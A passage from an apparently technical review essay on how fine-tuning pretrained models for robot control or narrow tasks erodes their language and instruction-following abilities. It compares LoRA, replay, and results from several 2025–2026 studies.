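In the most informative comparison, the model was still trained with LoRA, but ten tokens that Gemma rarely uses replaced the digits in the movements. This version answered image questions about as well as VLM2VLA but succeeded in only 9 of 30 Ash Ketchum trials, compared with 18 of 30 for VLM2VLA. A model can apparently keep its knowledge and still fail to use it when choosing a movement.

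Hancock and colleagues attribute most of the retained knowledge to LoRA. This is plausible, but they don't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data. They also used Gemini, a much larger model, to describe the steps of each demonstration, so the training data has more varied language than it would with one instruction per recording. They also use Gemini during each trial to determine whether to repeat a step. The method is slow, with a median of 6.1 seconds per round of actions, and it can't rotate the gripper.

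### Keeping old tasks is a different test

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026) seems to contradict the idea that robot training erodes pretrained models. Models learned ten LIBERO tasks one after another while replaying some data from earlier tasks. With 20% of the old data, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 3 points for GR00T N1.5 and rose by 2 for π0, while small models trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points. With only 2%, the pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50.

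Without replay, π0 lost 70 points on one group of tasks and GR00T lost 75. But π0 could relearn a forgotten task in 6–11% of the original training steps, so it had retained much of what it needed.

All of these results are for old tasks, tested with the instructions used in training. A robot could still perform all ten tasks while treating each instruction as an arbitrary label, so the study doesn't show that it can still follow unseen instructions. One of its experiments even fits the distortion account, because with very little replay, swapping in the backbone saved after training on the next task hurt the old task more than swapping in the action module saved at that point.

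Replaying general image-and-text data might protect the wider knowledge a robot model needs to follow unseen instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. π0.5 trains on such data, yet Hancock and colleagues measured its TextVQA score at only 10.0.

### What carries over to text-only models

Applying these results to small text-only models requires some inference. Ordinary instruction tuning reuses the pretrained output layer, so there is usually no random head to send misleading gradients, and Kumar's mechanism should be weaker than in robot models. It could return when a developer adds a classification head or new tokens, and training those parts alone first would be a sensible precaution. Kim and colleagues' new tokens, which have random vectors, would be a good test case.

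Fine-tuning on narrow data can do damage even when no new parts are added to the model. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning text models on one task generally improved performance on that task and worsened it on others. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-8B reached almost the same loss on held-out task examples (0.13 and 0.14), but its IFEval scores were 0.15 and 0.39. The run that scored 0.15 kept the learning rate high throughout instead of lowering it.

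LoRA may not protect much against this erosion. In the same study, it matched or beat full fine-tuning on the trained task, but neither method was consistently better at preserving IFEval scores. LoRA trains fewer values, but they can still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

The content of the tuning data may matter more. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that four of five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 Chat 7B, including one tuned without images, followed instructions less well than the original. A small text model would probably keep more of its pretrained advantage with varied instructions and a modest learning rate than with LoRA alone, but none of these studies compares those choices on unseen words, phrasings and tasks.
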